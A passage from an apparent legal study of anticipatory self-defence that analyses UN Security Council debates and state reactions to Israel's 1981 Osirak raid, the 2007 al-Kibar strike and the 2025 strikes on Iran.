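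Eklund then said the reactor could make up to about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, but only if its operators surrounded the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium. An inspector would see the blanket just by looking. Israel had also said it had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor, and later corrected the depth to four metres. Eklund said his inspectors knew the room well. It held the machinery for the control rods, and its concrete and steel shielding made it useless for producing plutonium.

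Blum answered with a memorandum by three French scientists who doubted that inspections would work. Inspectors visited Osirak only three or four times a year, gave notice, and could look only at what Iraq had declared. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq told them they could not come to Baghdad. The scientists also believed that Iraq already had enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which is hard to reconcile with Blum's statement a week earlier that one bomb would take 36 kilograms.

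The two sides were closer on the physics than their speeches suggest. A French nuclear official in Washington, whom Blum quoted from the *New York Times*, accepted that Osirak could have made about 5 kilograms of plutonium a year. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone would notice in time. Blum had a point, since only someone at the site could easily see a blanket, and Eklund admitted that the IAEA had postponed its early June inspection because of meetings in Vienna. But French technicians also worked there, more than a hundred of them according to Cuba's delegate at the UN Security Council's *2281st Meeting* (1981).

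If Blum was right about the inspections, Iraq might have built a bomb without being caught. Even then, it might not have used it, and Blum's only evidence that it would was Iraq's record and its threats.

### The replies

Olara Otunnu of Uganda applied the Caroline standard at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) on 15 June. Israel's prime minister and air force commander had said that the raid followed months of planning and rehearsal, and Otunnu argued that it therefore could not meet the requirement of "no moment for deliberation". The argument is weak as he put it, because air forces rehearse for emergencies that may never come, and a well-prepared strike can still respond to a sudden need. His stronger argument was that a research centre is not an armed attack. He could recall no case in which the Council had accepted a plea of self-defence without an armed attack.

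Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone used the same standard at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). He reminded Israel that it had told the Council in 1951 that a state cannot plead self-defence unless an armed attack has taken place or is imminent.

Britain's ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, told the UN Security Council that Israel had not been responding to an armed attack and that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense". He quoted Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who had called the raid "a grave breach of international law". Parsons denied that his government felt the private relief some people had attributed to governments, and said that Britain did not believe Iraq had the capacity to make material for nuclear weapons.

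France had built the reactor and lost a citizen in the raid, so it was not a neutral witness on the facts. Its ambassador, Mr. Leprette, said that Osirak was an exact copy of a civil research reactor near Paris, and that a country wanting a bomb would choose simpler equipment. He also objected on principle, asking where it would end if a state could make itself the judge of another's intentions even when the other was obeying the rules on nuclear energy.

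Noel Dorr of Ireland told the UN Security Council that Israel's claim of self-defence rested on predictions that Iraq would secretly develop a bomb within three to five years and would then use it on Israel. Dorr doubted the second prediction, because a nuclear attack on Israel would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. But he argued that even if both predictions were correct, this definition of self-defence was "impossibly wide", since it would allow force against "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed". By the same reasoning, Iraq could bomb Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons.

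Dorr added that on at least three occasions since 1945, states must have been tempted to strike rivals that were about to acquire nuclear weapons, but had refrained. He did not identify the occasions. The states' restraint is consistent with a rule against such strikes, but they may have refrained because they feared the consequences, in which case their restraint would be weak evidence of what they thought the law required.

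Other delegates focused on what Israel could have done instead. Japan's ambassador said Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Pakistan's ambassador told the UN Security Council that even a state under threat must go to the United Nations first.

### The American position

Shortly before the vote, Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the UN Security Council that the raid had shocked her government, which had promptly condemned it, and that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted". She also spoke warmly of Israel as an ally and quoted President Ronald Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move".

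After the vote, Kirkpatrick explained it in narrower terms. She said the American judgement that Israel had violated the Charter was "based on the conviction that Israel failed to exhaust peaceful means", which is an objection about necessity. She did not say whether an attack on Israel had been imminent, or whether the start-up of a reactor could ever make one imminent.

The United States neither accepted nor rejected Blum's argument about timing. Supporters of the last-window test can fairly cite the lack of a rejection, but a government that finds one requirement unmet has no need to discuss the rest.

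### Resolution 487 and what followed

All fifteen members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*. In it the Council:

- strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of "the norms of international conduct";
- called on Israel to refrain from any such acts, or threats of them, in future;
- described the attack as a serious threat to the IAEA's inspection system;
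- recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programs;
- called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently;
- considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress".

The Council did not impose sanctions or use the word "aggression". Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, blamed the American veto. Kirkpatrick had said her government would not approve anything unfairly punitive or harmful to Israel's basic interests, and the rest of the Council settled for a text she could support. Blum said Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

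The General Assembly went further on 13 November 1981. In resolution 36/27 it called the raid an act of aggression, demanded compensation, and urged states to stop supplying Israel with arms. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions, and only Israel and the United States voted against it. Because the text covered much more than the legality of the raid, the abstentions are weak evidence of what those governments thought about self-defence. For the same reason, the American vote against it did not mean that the United States had abandoned the June condemnation.

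The consequences for Israel were minor. The United States delayed the delivery of four F-16 fighters, the type Israel had used in the raid. The Soviet ambassador pointed out to the UN Security Council that Israel already had 53 of them. The United States lifted its hold on deliveries in August. The IAEA's board had recommended that its member states consider suspending Israel's rights of membership, but in September they only cut off its technical assistance. Israel did not compensate Iraq, and it has never opened its reactor at Dimona to IAEA inspectors.

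The Nicaragua judges asked whether states treat a departure from the rule as a breach. Every member of the Council, including Israel's closest ally, treated the Osirak strike as one, so weak enforcement does not show that states failed to take the rule seriously.

### The Begin doctrine

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had described the policy behind the raid more broadly than Blum did. Hammadi told the UN Security Council that Begin, at a press conference on 10 June, promised that Israel would do its utmost to wreck any replacement Iraq started to build. Dorr summarised Israel's position as refusing to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. By 16 June Yemen's delegate, Mr. Alaini, was calling this the "Begin doctrine" at the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), and the name is still used.

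The doctrine is a policy and contains no legal test. It applies to any enemy's weapons program at any stage, whether or not an attack is near or a later strike would still work. Blum's argument about the start-up date could justify only a single raid that summer, but Begin promised more raids whenever Israel thought them necessary.

Begin's statement probably hurt Blum's case. Dorr understood Israel to be claiming that its security needs could justify an attack "at any time", with Israel as the only judge. Kuwait's foreign minister, speaking for the Arab League, complained to the UN Security Council that Israel's idea of its security had no fixed limits in place or time. Both men were responding to Begin's doctrine at least as much as to the raid. It is impossible to know whether Blum's narrower argument would have done better without Begin's statement.

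The Council's call to refrain from future attacks "or threats thereof" makes most sense as an answer to Begin's doctrine, and Japan's delegate stressed that phrase after the vote. All fifteen members therefore rejected the doctrine as a policy for the future, but they were much less clear about when, if ever, a state may strike first.

### What the vote proves

In Resolution 487, the Council quoted only the ban on force in Article 2(4) and declared that Israel had violated the Charter. It did not mention self-defence, Article 51 or imminence. The vote is excellent evidence that states considered the raid unlawful, but their reasons have to come from the speeches.

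Eleven delegations gave reasons specific enough to sort. Nine were members of the Council. Sierra Leone and Pakistan took part without a vote.

| State | No armed attack had occurred | No attack was imminent | Peaceful means remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Yes | | |
| Mexico | Yes | | Yes |
| Uganda | Yes | Yes | |
| Sierra Leone | | Yes | Yes |
| Niger | | Yes | |
| Britain | | Yes | |
| Ireland | | Yes | |
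| United States | | | Yes |
| Japan | | | Yes |
| Philippines | | | Yes |
| Pakistan | | | Yes |

Spain and Mexico rejected all anticipatory force. Spain's ambassador, Mr. de Piniés, told the UN Security Council that Article 51 limits self-defence to cases of armed attack and that a right of preventive action would be a return to "the law of the jungle". Mexico's ambassador, Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, the Council's president that month, said that a state cannot invoke self-defence "when no armed attack has taken place".

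The states in the middle column used a test under which an imminent attack could justify force. Niger's delegate told the UN Security Council that Israel had not faced an imminent attack that it could prove. Koroma's wording is the clearest, because he treated an attack that "is imminent" as an alternative to one that has taken place. Britain is harder to place because Parsons also mentioned the absence of an armed attack, but he would have had little reason to discuss an "instant or overwhelming necessity" if only an actual attack could justify force.

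The Irish and Ugandan statements should be read with some caution. Ireland's Dorr noted Israel's view that self-defence must cover imminent attacks but took no position on it, because Israel's claim went "well beyond this". Uganda's Otunnu found that Israel failed both the Caroline standard and a strict reading of Article 51, so his speech can support either school.

Muñoz Ledo's summary of the Council debate overstated support for the strict reading, which he listed among the points on which speakers had agreed. They had agreed in condemning Israel, but several had judged the raid by whether the threat was imminent, and Kirkpatrick relied on a different ground. Many others, including China and the Soviet Union, denounced preventive attacks without saying whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force.

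Many delegates spoke at length about Palestine, Lebanon and American arms sales, and would probably have condemned any Israeli raid that month. The most informative statements come from governments that were friendly to Israel or had no such quarrel with it. Britain, Ireland, Japan and the United States all called the raid unlawful, and France did so while declaring its commitment to Israel's security.

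A more serious difficulty is that most speakers believed the IAEA. Since they thought there was no weapons program, they did not have to decide whether another state could lawfully bomb one. The most informative speeches about the law are therefore those that assumed, for the sake of argument, that Israel was right about the facts.

Dorr made that assumption and still found the claim far too broad. So did Mr. Arcilla of the Philippines. He told the UN Security Council that the raid was contrary to international law and the Charter even if Iraq had designed the reactor to make bombs, and even if it "was about to go 'hot'". Of these delegates, Arcilla came nearest to rejecting the last-window argument itself, because he held that a closing window would not make the raid lawful.

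Two speeches are not enough to establish a rule, but no member of the Council accepted Blum's request that other states recognise a wider right of self-defence for the nuclear age. The American statement did not entirely rule out such a claim by a later state, which would have to show that every peaceful means had failed. Israel's case was weak on that point because it had complained to Iraq's suppliers and to the General Assembly but, as Koroma said, had not brought its evidence to the Security Council.

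## The 2007 al-Kibar strike: no claim and almost no protest

Israel bombed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. It had openly defended its earlier raid on Osirak, but it did not admit to this strike for more than ten years. When it finally did, it offered no legal justification. The Security Council never debated the strike, and few governments condemned it. Lawyers disagree about whether this silence shows that states have come to accept such strikes.

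### From the bombing to the admission

Eight Israeli jets flew to the site at low altitude, according to the Israeli military's account in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). Three days after the raid, Syria complained in letters to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace and dropped munitions, but it did not report any destruction. It later maintained that the building was an ordinary military installation. Israel said nothing, and its military censor barred Israeli media from publishing details not attributed to foreign sources.

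American intelligence officials gave the first detailed public account on 24 April 2008, in briefings to Congress and reporters. They said Syria had been building a reactor with North Korean help. They were confident about the reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found the plant it would need to extract plutonium from the fuel. President Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, that Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the site. WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018) quotes a newspaper's interpretation of the memoir, that Bush "quietly approved" of the raid.

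In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared to the agency. Israel confirmed the strike on 21 March 2018 and released cockpit footage, photographs and intelligence documents.

### What Israel said about its reasons

The Israeli military said in 2018 that the reactor had been months away from activation, as Reuters' *Israel admits bombing suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, warns Iran* (2018) reports. According to *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor*, by the news agency JNS, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted to bomb as soon as possible, while Bush and Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, urged him to wait.

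If the reactor was months from starting up, the last date for a strike (W) may not have arrived by 6 September, and two of the people best placed to know thought Israel could wait a while. The feared attack (A) was much further off. After starting the reactor, Syria would still have had to run it, extract the plutonium and build a weapon, so the gap between the two dates was probably years, as it had been at Osirak.

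Israeli officials did not offer a legal argument for the strike when Israel admitted it in 2018. Israel Katz, the intelligence minister, wrote that Israel would never let nuclear weapons reach those who threaten its existence, "Syria then, and Iran today", as quoted in The World's *Israel admits 2007 strike on Syria reactor, warns Iran about nukes* (2018). The chief of staff, Gadi Eizenkot, said in JNS's *IDF Chief* that the message of the strike was that Israel would not tolerate existential threats. Both statements repeat the Begin doctrine, and Michael Schmitt lists the raid as an instance of it in Articles of War. The doctrine is a policy, so it is weak evidence of what Israel thought the law allowed.

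In *The Al-Kibar Strike* (2018), the legal scholar Elena Chachko looked through the interviews and reports for signs of a legal position. She found one brief mention of a lawyer, Attorney General Meni Mazuz, who had helped draft the government decision authorising the raid. He may well have advised on whether the raid was lawful, but other states cannot accept or reject legal advice that a government keeps private.

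Christine Gray, a scholar of the law on the use of force, took Israel's long silence as a possible sign that it did not consider pre-emption a plausible legal defence. Chachko thinks the 2018 interviews suggest instead that Israel wanted President Bashar al-Assad to be able to deny that he had a nuclear program, so that he would not feel obliged to retaliate. The need for secrecy also explains why Israel sent no Article 51 letter.

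Chachko's explanation fits 2007 well, but not 2018. By then Israel was publishing footage of the raid and using the raid to warn Iran, so it no longer had a secret to protect, yet it still made no legal claim. Perhaps it saw no benefit in reopening an argument it had lost 15 to 0 in the Security Council in 1981.

### Who protested

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's admission | The next day | After ten and a half years |
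| Israel's legal claim | Self-defence | None |
| The reactor | Declared to the IAEA | Undeclared |
| Security Council | Unanimous condemnation | No debate or resolution |
| United States | Voted to condemn | Tacitly encouraged the raid |
| Arab governments | Condemned the raid | Mostly silent |

Syria protested without saying what Israel had hit. North Korea, the reactor's suspected supplier, condemned the raid within days. Ditz's *Israel Publicly Admits 2007 Attack on Syria ‘Nuclear Reactor’* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, considered the raid a violation of international law. He spoke for an agency, so his view is not evidence of what any state believed.

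The largest protest came later, from the Non-Aligned Movement, and both sides of the scholarly debate at first overlooked it. Chachko and her main critic, Kevin Jon Heller, argued in 2018 about how to interpret the Movement's silence. A reader who had published an article on the strike then pointed out, in the comments on Heller's post, that the Movement had condemned it in 2012. Its ministers had already condemned "the Israeli attack against a Syrian facility" as a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter" in the *NAM Bali Final Document* (2011), if not earlier. Heads of state and government repeated the sentence at the Movement's Tehran summit (2012), and ministers did so again in the *NAM Algiers Final Document* (2014).

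The ministers relied on the ban on force against a state's territorial integrity and did not discuss self-defence. They also avoided saying what the building was. Another paragraph in the same documents condemns attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, including unfinished ones, but does not mention al-Kibar. The ministers' condemnation of the strike therefore did not depend on Syria's denial that it was building a reactor.

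The repeated sentence, like the Movement's 2019 declaration, is only weak evidence of what each member thought. The 2012 and 2014 versions even kept a clause welcoming Syria's cooperation with the IAEA, although the agency had by then found that Syria should have declared the building. But the members had two opportunities to drop the sentence if the discovery of a secret reactor had changed their view of the strike, and they kept it both times.

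### When silence counts as acceptance

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that a failure to react over time may be evidence of opinio juris if states "were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction" (Conclusion 10(3)). States must also have known what happened.

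In September 2007 most governments did not know enough to judge the strike, because Israel had not admitted to it and Syria's complaint had not mentioned the target. The American briefing in April 2008 supplied most of the facts, and the IAEA's finding in 2011 confirmed the most important one. After that, governments knew what Israel had bombed but still did not know what legal right Israel thought it had to bomb it.

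*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), by Dustin Lewis, Naz Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum of Harvard Law School, defines silence as the lack of a public response to a legal position that a state has communicated, or to conduct that reflects one. Israel had not communicated a legal position on al-Kibar, and whether the bombing reflected one is disputed, so the lack of protest may not count as silence under this definition. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum also counted more than 400 Article 51 letters up to 2018 and found that the UN does not routinely make its members aware of them. Governments can therefore miss even an express claim of self-defence, and Israel did not make one for al-Kibar.

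Once they knew the facts, states were free to speak. Any member of the Security Council could have asked for a meeting, and the Non-Aligned ministers condemned the raid without waiting for Israel to admit to it. Syria was in the most awkward position, because a fuller complaint would have drawn attention to a reactor it had hidden from inspectors. Other governments in the region also had political and strategic reasons to keep quiet, which makes it harder to infer a legal opinion from their silence.

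The most contested condition is whether the circumstances called for a reaction. Heller argued in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018) that they did not, because a state need not respond to an act that nobody has tried to justify in law. Otherwise, every government would have to guess the legal theory behind each use of force and denounce it in case it was wrong. In his view, states can acquiesce only in a rule that the acting state has invoked.

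Chachko replied in the comments that the Commission did not limit the condition in this way. Its commentary refers to practice that affects the interests of the silent state, usually unfavourably, and she thought that either the strike or the 2018 admission might qualify. She is right that the text is broader than Heller's rule, but it helps her only with states whose interests the strike affected. Syria, the most obvious of these, protested. To include Norway or Chile, she would have to say that any breach of the ban on force affects every state. Every government would then be expected to comment on almost every border clash, and Lewis and his co-authors note that states could not possibly comment on everything.

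Heller's argument is strongest on what the silent states would have accepted. A government that said nothing might have approved of strikes on any hostile reactor, or only on a secret one, or only by a country already formally at war with the reactor's owner, as Israel was with Syria. Or it might have thought the strike illegal but been glad that someone else carried it out. Israel never said which rule it was applying, so nobody can tell which one the silence supports.

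The Non-Aligned states, however, condemned the strike almost seven years before Israel admitted to it, without waiting for a legal claim. He supposed that they had kept quiet because Israel had claimed no legal right, and that they would have objected to an express claim. Correcting this strengthens his conclusion about those 120 states, since there is no long silence from them to interpret.

### The case for growing tolerance

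Chachko's argument is more cautious than Heller's reply might suggest. She wrote that it would be "unwise to jump to the conclusion" that silent states had acquiesced, and agreed that without a legal justification Israel's opinio juris was missing. But she thought the contrast with 1981 was significant. Al-Kibar was secret, probably military, and closer to Israel than Osirak, so Israel could have argued more plausibly in 2007 that this was its last opportunity to stop an existential threat. The muted response could mean that some states would consider that argument in such extreme circumstances.

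The order of events weakens this argument. Governments could not have excused the strike because of a secret reactor in September 2007, when neither Israel nor Syria had acknowledged that one existed. Secrecy on both sides better explains their initial silence, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* concludes. Chachko also suggests that Assad's attacks on civilians made governments reluctant to defend Syria's sovereignty, and that the Islamic State might have captured the reactor had it survived. Both points may help explain the lack of criticism in 2018, but not the silence in 2007, because the civil war began in 2011 and the Islamic State took the area later.

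States' near silence between April 2008 and 2011 is harder to dismiss, because they had most of the facts by then and Syria was not yet at war. Britain, Ireland and Japan had all called the Osirak raid unlawful, but they do not appear to have objected to the al-Kibar strike. They probably minded the loss of a secret reactor much less than the loss of an inspected one. This is evidence of political tolerance. A future claimant might also infer that some governments would be slow to condemn a similar strike, but it does not show that they would think it lawful.

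Scholars have often drawn more from silence than this, attaching legal significance to it after, for example, Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda and Colombia's 2008 attack on a rebel camp in Ecuador. Lewis and his co-authors found that such arguments more often than not favour a wider right to use force. Their full paper, *Quantum of Silence* (2019), concludes that no amount of silence has clear legal force by itself. It says that only certain "qualified" forms of silence may have legal effects, and warns lawyers against presuming these lightly.

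The same dispute arose over Israel's later attacks on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, inside Syria. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general, suggested that other states had implicitly accepted the American and British view of imminence by not condemning the attacks. Heller replied in *Charlie Dunlap's Defence of Israel's Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria* (Opinio Juris, 2017) that Israel had not claimed anticipatory self-defence for those attacks either.

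Regional governments protested more after Assad fell in December 2024, when Israel bombed much of Syria's remaining arsenal and sent troops across the line in the Golan Heights. Türkiye, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Egypt all condemned Israel's actions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence*. They objected to the seizure of territory as well as the bombing, so their statements do not clearly show how they viewed strikes on weapons alone. The statements still make it difficult to treat the Arab silence of 2007 as lasting consent to Israel disarming Syria by force.

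## The 2025 strikes on Iran: the letters to the Security Council and the reactions of states

Israel kept silent about al-Kibar for more than ten years, but it announced its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 and defended it in the Security Council the same day. Four days later it sent the Council a letter containing the phrase "last window of opportunity". The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and sent its own letter on 27 June. As in 1981, governments had a stated argument to answer, but this time many of them avoided doing so.

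### From 12 to 27 June

The order of events comes from the Council's records and from Galbraith's *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2025) in the American Journal of International Law.

- **12 June:** The IAEA's governing board finds Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.
- **13 June:** Israel bombs nuclear sites, missile bases and military headquarters, and kills generals and nuclear scientists. Iran fires drones and missiles at Israel. The Security Council meets that afternoon.
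- **15 June:** American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks in Oman, but do not meet.
- **17 June:** Israel writes to the Council.
- **20 June:** The Council meets again.
- **22 June:** The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the Council holds a third meeting.
- **23 June:** Iran fires missiles at an American base in Qatar after warning the Qataris. President Donald Trump announces a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.
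- **24 June:** The Council discusses Iran's nuclear program, with the ceasefire in place.
- **27 June:** The United States writes to the Council.

### Israel's letter

In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar wrote the text, and Danny Danon, the ambassador to the UN, forwarded it. Sa'ar called the operation "a measure of last resort" and wrote that diplomacy had "proved ineffective".

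These claims of imminence and necessity are the language of self-defence, but Sa'ar did not cite Article 51 or use the term "self-defence". He wrote that Israel was acting in accordance with international law "to defend its security and very existence". Danon had not used the term either when he spoke at the UN Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025) on 13 June. The American delegate, Mr. Pitt, did use it, saying that Israel had "advised us that action was necessary for its self-defence".

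On the first day of the strikes, Iran accused Israel of violating Article 2(4) and reserved its right to respond under Article 51 (Iravani and Araghchi, 2025, *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*). Iran's claim was simpler than Israel's because bombs had already fallen on Iranian territory, so Iran did not need to show that an attack was imminent.

Sa'ar's letter did not expressly invoke self-defence under Article 51. Galbraith nonetheless calls it an "Article 51 Letter" in her notes. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took note of it alongside a later Iranian letter, and reminded Israel and Iran that a right of self-defence does not release a state from its other obligations. Galbraith and the ministry were probably right to treat Sa'ar's letter as a self-defence claim, since the Council had not authorised the attack and the Charter offers no other suitable ground.

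The omission still makes the letter weaker evidence of opinio juris than Israel's speeches about Osirak. In 1981 Yehuda Blum named Article 51 and argued for his reading of it. Sa'ar did not specify which rule Israel was applying, and his mention of an "ongoing armed conflict" suggested a different argument. Governments that wanted to agree with him could not have been sure which legal argument they were accepting.

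### What the window was for

Sa'ar used the word "imminent" for the threat from the two weapons programs, for "additional Iranian missile and proxy attacks", and finally for "Iranian attacks" in general, but not for a nuclear attack in particular. He made a separate claim about the closing window, which he described as the last chance "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

The last-window test is met only when the last chance to stop an attack is about to disappear. Sa'ar was describing the last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a bomb, which may come much earlier. If Iran obtained a bomb, it might keep it for decades without using it, as other nuclear states have done. Israel could meanwhile threaten retaliation, try to shoot down missiles, or strike a launcher that Iran was preparing to use. Sa'ar's date is therefore the same as W, the last date on which a strike could prevent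 an attack, only if nothing Israel did after Iran had the bomb would work.

That assumption can be defended. Sa'ar noted that Iranian missiles could reach Israel "within minutes", and a few nuclear warheads hidden among thousands of ordinary missiles would be very hard to find in time. But he did not make this argument. He made an imminence claim that was mostly about missiles and proxies and a last-chance claim about nuclear weapons, without connecting the two.

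Without that step, the letter's argument goes further than the governments most open to the last-window test have accepted. As British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright denied that a state may use force to stop a threat from materialising. The Chatham House Principles also require a hostile intent to use the weapon. Israel could reply that Iran's leaders had announced their intent, and Sa'ar quoted the Supreme Leader calling Israel "a cancerous tumor". That supports the claim of intent but doesn't show when an attack would come. A rule that allows force to stop an enemy from acquiring a weapon is closer to the Begin doctrine than to Schmitt's test.

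The two claims also cover different targets. The threat of missile attacks might justify strikes on launchers and command posts, and the nuclear claim might justify strikes on enrichment plants. Galbraith's list of targets includes a prison that held political prisoners, which neither claim covers.

Sa'ar also did not say when the window would close. Blum had given the Council a start-up date for Osirak that other governments could check. Sa'ar referred to a "critical development" in a secret program but did not say what the development was. He gave a timetable only for missiles, saying Iran planned to produce 10,000 within three years.

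Danon had been more specific on 13 June, when he told the UN Security Council that Iran could have produced enough material for several bombs "within days". Iran would still have had to build that material into a weapon. He also described a plan by Iran, Hizbullah and Hamas for mass missile fire from five countries, followed by raids across Israel's borders, and said it was "nearing execution".

If Danon's claim was true, it is Israel's best under the older standard of imminence, because it concerns an attack that was about to happen. But Danon gave the Council no evidence for the plan, and the attack he described was conventional. In his letter four days later, Sa'ar wrote of an Iranian war plan that included ground invasions, but did not repeat that the plan was close to execution.

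### The American letter

Dorothy Shea, the acting head of the American mission to the UN, cited Article 51 in the first sentence of the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). She reported that the United States had exercised its right of collective self-defence because "peaceful measures were exhausted". She did not use the word "imminent" in the letter. She said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop the threat of Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon".

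Shea did at least discuss whether Iran would use a bomb. She wrote that, given Iran's record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous to assume" that it would not. This reverses the burden of proof, because the judges in the Oil Platforms case required the state claiming self-defence to prove its facts, whereas Shea asked the Council not to assume that Iran would leave a bomb unused. She also wrote of a "potential nuclear device", so she was not claiming that Iran already had one.

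A state may use collective self-defence only to help another state that has a right to defend itself. As Galbraith explains, the American claim therefore depends on whether Israel's attack was lawful. If it was, the United States could join in, provided its strikes were necessary and proportionate. Otherwise, Iran was the victim on 13 June, and the United States was helping the attacker.

Shea recalled decades of Iranian attacks on Israel, including the missiles of 2024, and wrote that Israel had "responded to the threat posed by Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes". She did not say that an attack on Israel had been imminent in June 2025, or that a window had been closing. Sa'ar had claimed imminence but did not cite Article 51, so neither government set out the whole argument in one letter.

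By 22 June Iran had been firing missiles at Israeli cities for nine days. The United States could have relied less on Israel's case by presenting its raid as a defence against those missiles, but Shea wrote that the raid was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". Bombing an enrichment plant does not stop missiles already on their launchers. The defence argument would also have failed if Iran was lawfully defending itself, because a state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence.

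She could also have defended the strikes as a response to attacks on American troops, which her government had reported to the Council since January 2020. She mentioned those attacks, but mainly to show how dangerous Iran would be with a bomb.

Outsiders can check the letter's claim that diplomacy was exhausted better than they can check its other parts. The claim addresses an objection the United States itself made in 1981, when Jeane Kirkpatrick said that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means before bombing Osirak. Negotiators had held five rounds of talks since April 2025, and Galbraith writes that by June the prospects looked bleak. Shea blamed Iran for refusing to negotiate in good faith or to limit its enrichment.

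Other evidence counts against her view. JINSA's *Statements on Israel's Strike on Iran* (2025), a collection by an American security institute, includes a 12 June post in which Trump wrote, "We remain committed to a Diplomatic Resolution". The next day he said that a 60-day ultimatum had run out. Galbraith reports that about a week into the war, Trump said he would decide whether to bomb "within the next two weeks". Unless he meant to mislead Iran, he did not think the United States was about to lose its chance to act or that talks had become pointless.

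The American raid also casts doubt on Israel's "last window" argument. Israel had urged the United States to join the war because only American bombs could reach deep sites such as Fordow. By 13 June, Israel had therefore already lost any chance it ever had of destroying Fordow from the air, but the United States could still do so nine days later. The two allies were in the same position as D and P in the workshop and tunnel example. Israel could answer that no ally had promised to act, and that its own raids had cleared the way for the American bombers.

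### The Council meeting of 13 June

All fifteen members of the Council spoke at the emergency meeting on 13 June. The table sorts them by what they said about Israel's attack, and adds other governments that spoke there or that appear in JINSA's collection.

| Position on Israel's attack | Council members | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Algeria, China, Guyana, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone | Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Türkiye, six Gulf states |
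| Israel has a right to defend or protect itself | France, Greece, United States | Germany |
| No clear position on the law | Britain, Denmark, Panama, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea | Ukraine |

Russia's ambassador, Mr. Nebenzia, called the attack a "gross violation" of the Charter. China's ambassador, Mr. Fu Cong, said that Israel had violated Iran's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. Pakistan's ambassador, Mr. Ahmad, gave the fullest legal argument. He cited Article 2(4), the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression and Resolution 487, and asked the Council to reject any notion that would "distort, misuse and abuse the right of self-defence". Algeria's ambassador, Mr. Bendjama, came closest to addressing Israel's theory, saying that the Council could not tolerate "so-called pre-emptive strikes".

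Kuwait's delegate, Mr. Albanai, spoke for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. He told the UN Security Council that the attack was a flagrant violation of a member state's sovereignty and "a dangerous precedent". These statements carry more weight than Russia's, because the Gulf states are within range of Iran's missiles and have good reason to fear an Iranian bomb. They also had reason to fear Iranian retaliation, which may have made them more eager to distance themselves from Israel.

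The second group endorsed less than it may seem. Pitt told the Council that "Every sovereign nation has the right to defend itself, and Israel is no exception." Almost any government would agree, including several that condemned the attack, because the sentence leaves open whether the right covers a weapon that nobody has yet built. Mr. Bonnafont of France affirmed Israel's right "to protect itself and ensure its security" and asked all parties for the utmost restraint. Mr. Sekeris of Greece affirmed the same right and said it was essential to uphold the Charter's rules on force.

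None of the three said that the attack was a lawful exercise of the right, that an Iranian attack had been imminent, or that Israel had been about to lose its last chance. JINSA quotes a similar statement by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who affirmed Israel's right "to defend its existence and the security of its citizens" and urged both sides not to escalate.

Britain's ambassador, Dame Barbara Woodward, told the UN Security Council that Israel "needs to protect its people and security", which asserts a need but not a right. The International Court of Justice had held in the Congo case that a state's perceived security needs do not justify force. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's first statement called for restraint and did not mention the law.

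Some of the governments in the third row came closer than Britain to condemning Israel. Mrs. Blokar Drobič of Slovenia said there was "only one legitimate option", a political solution. Somalia's delegate recognised the right of self-defence but warned that force against a sovereign nation, "regardless of the justification", could undermine international law. Panama's delegate held back, saying his government did not yet know enough about Iran's breaches to draw firm conclusions.

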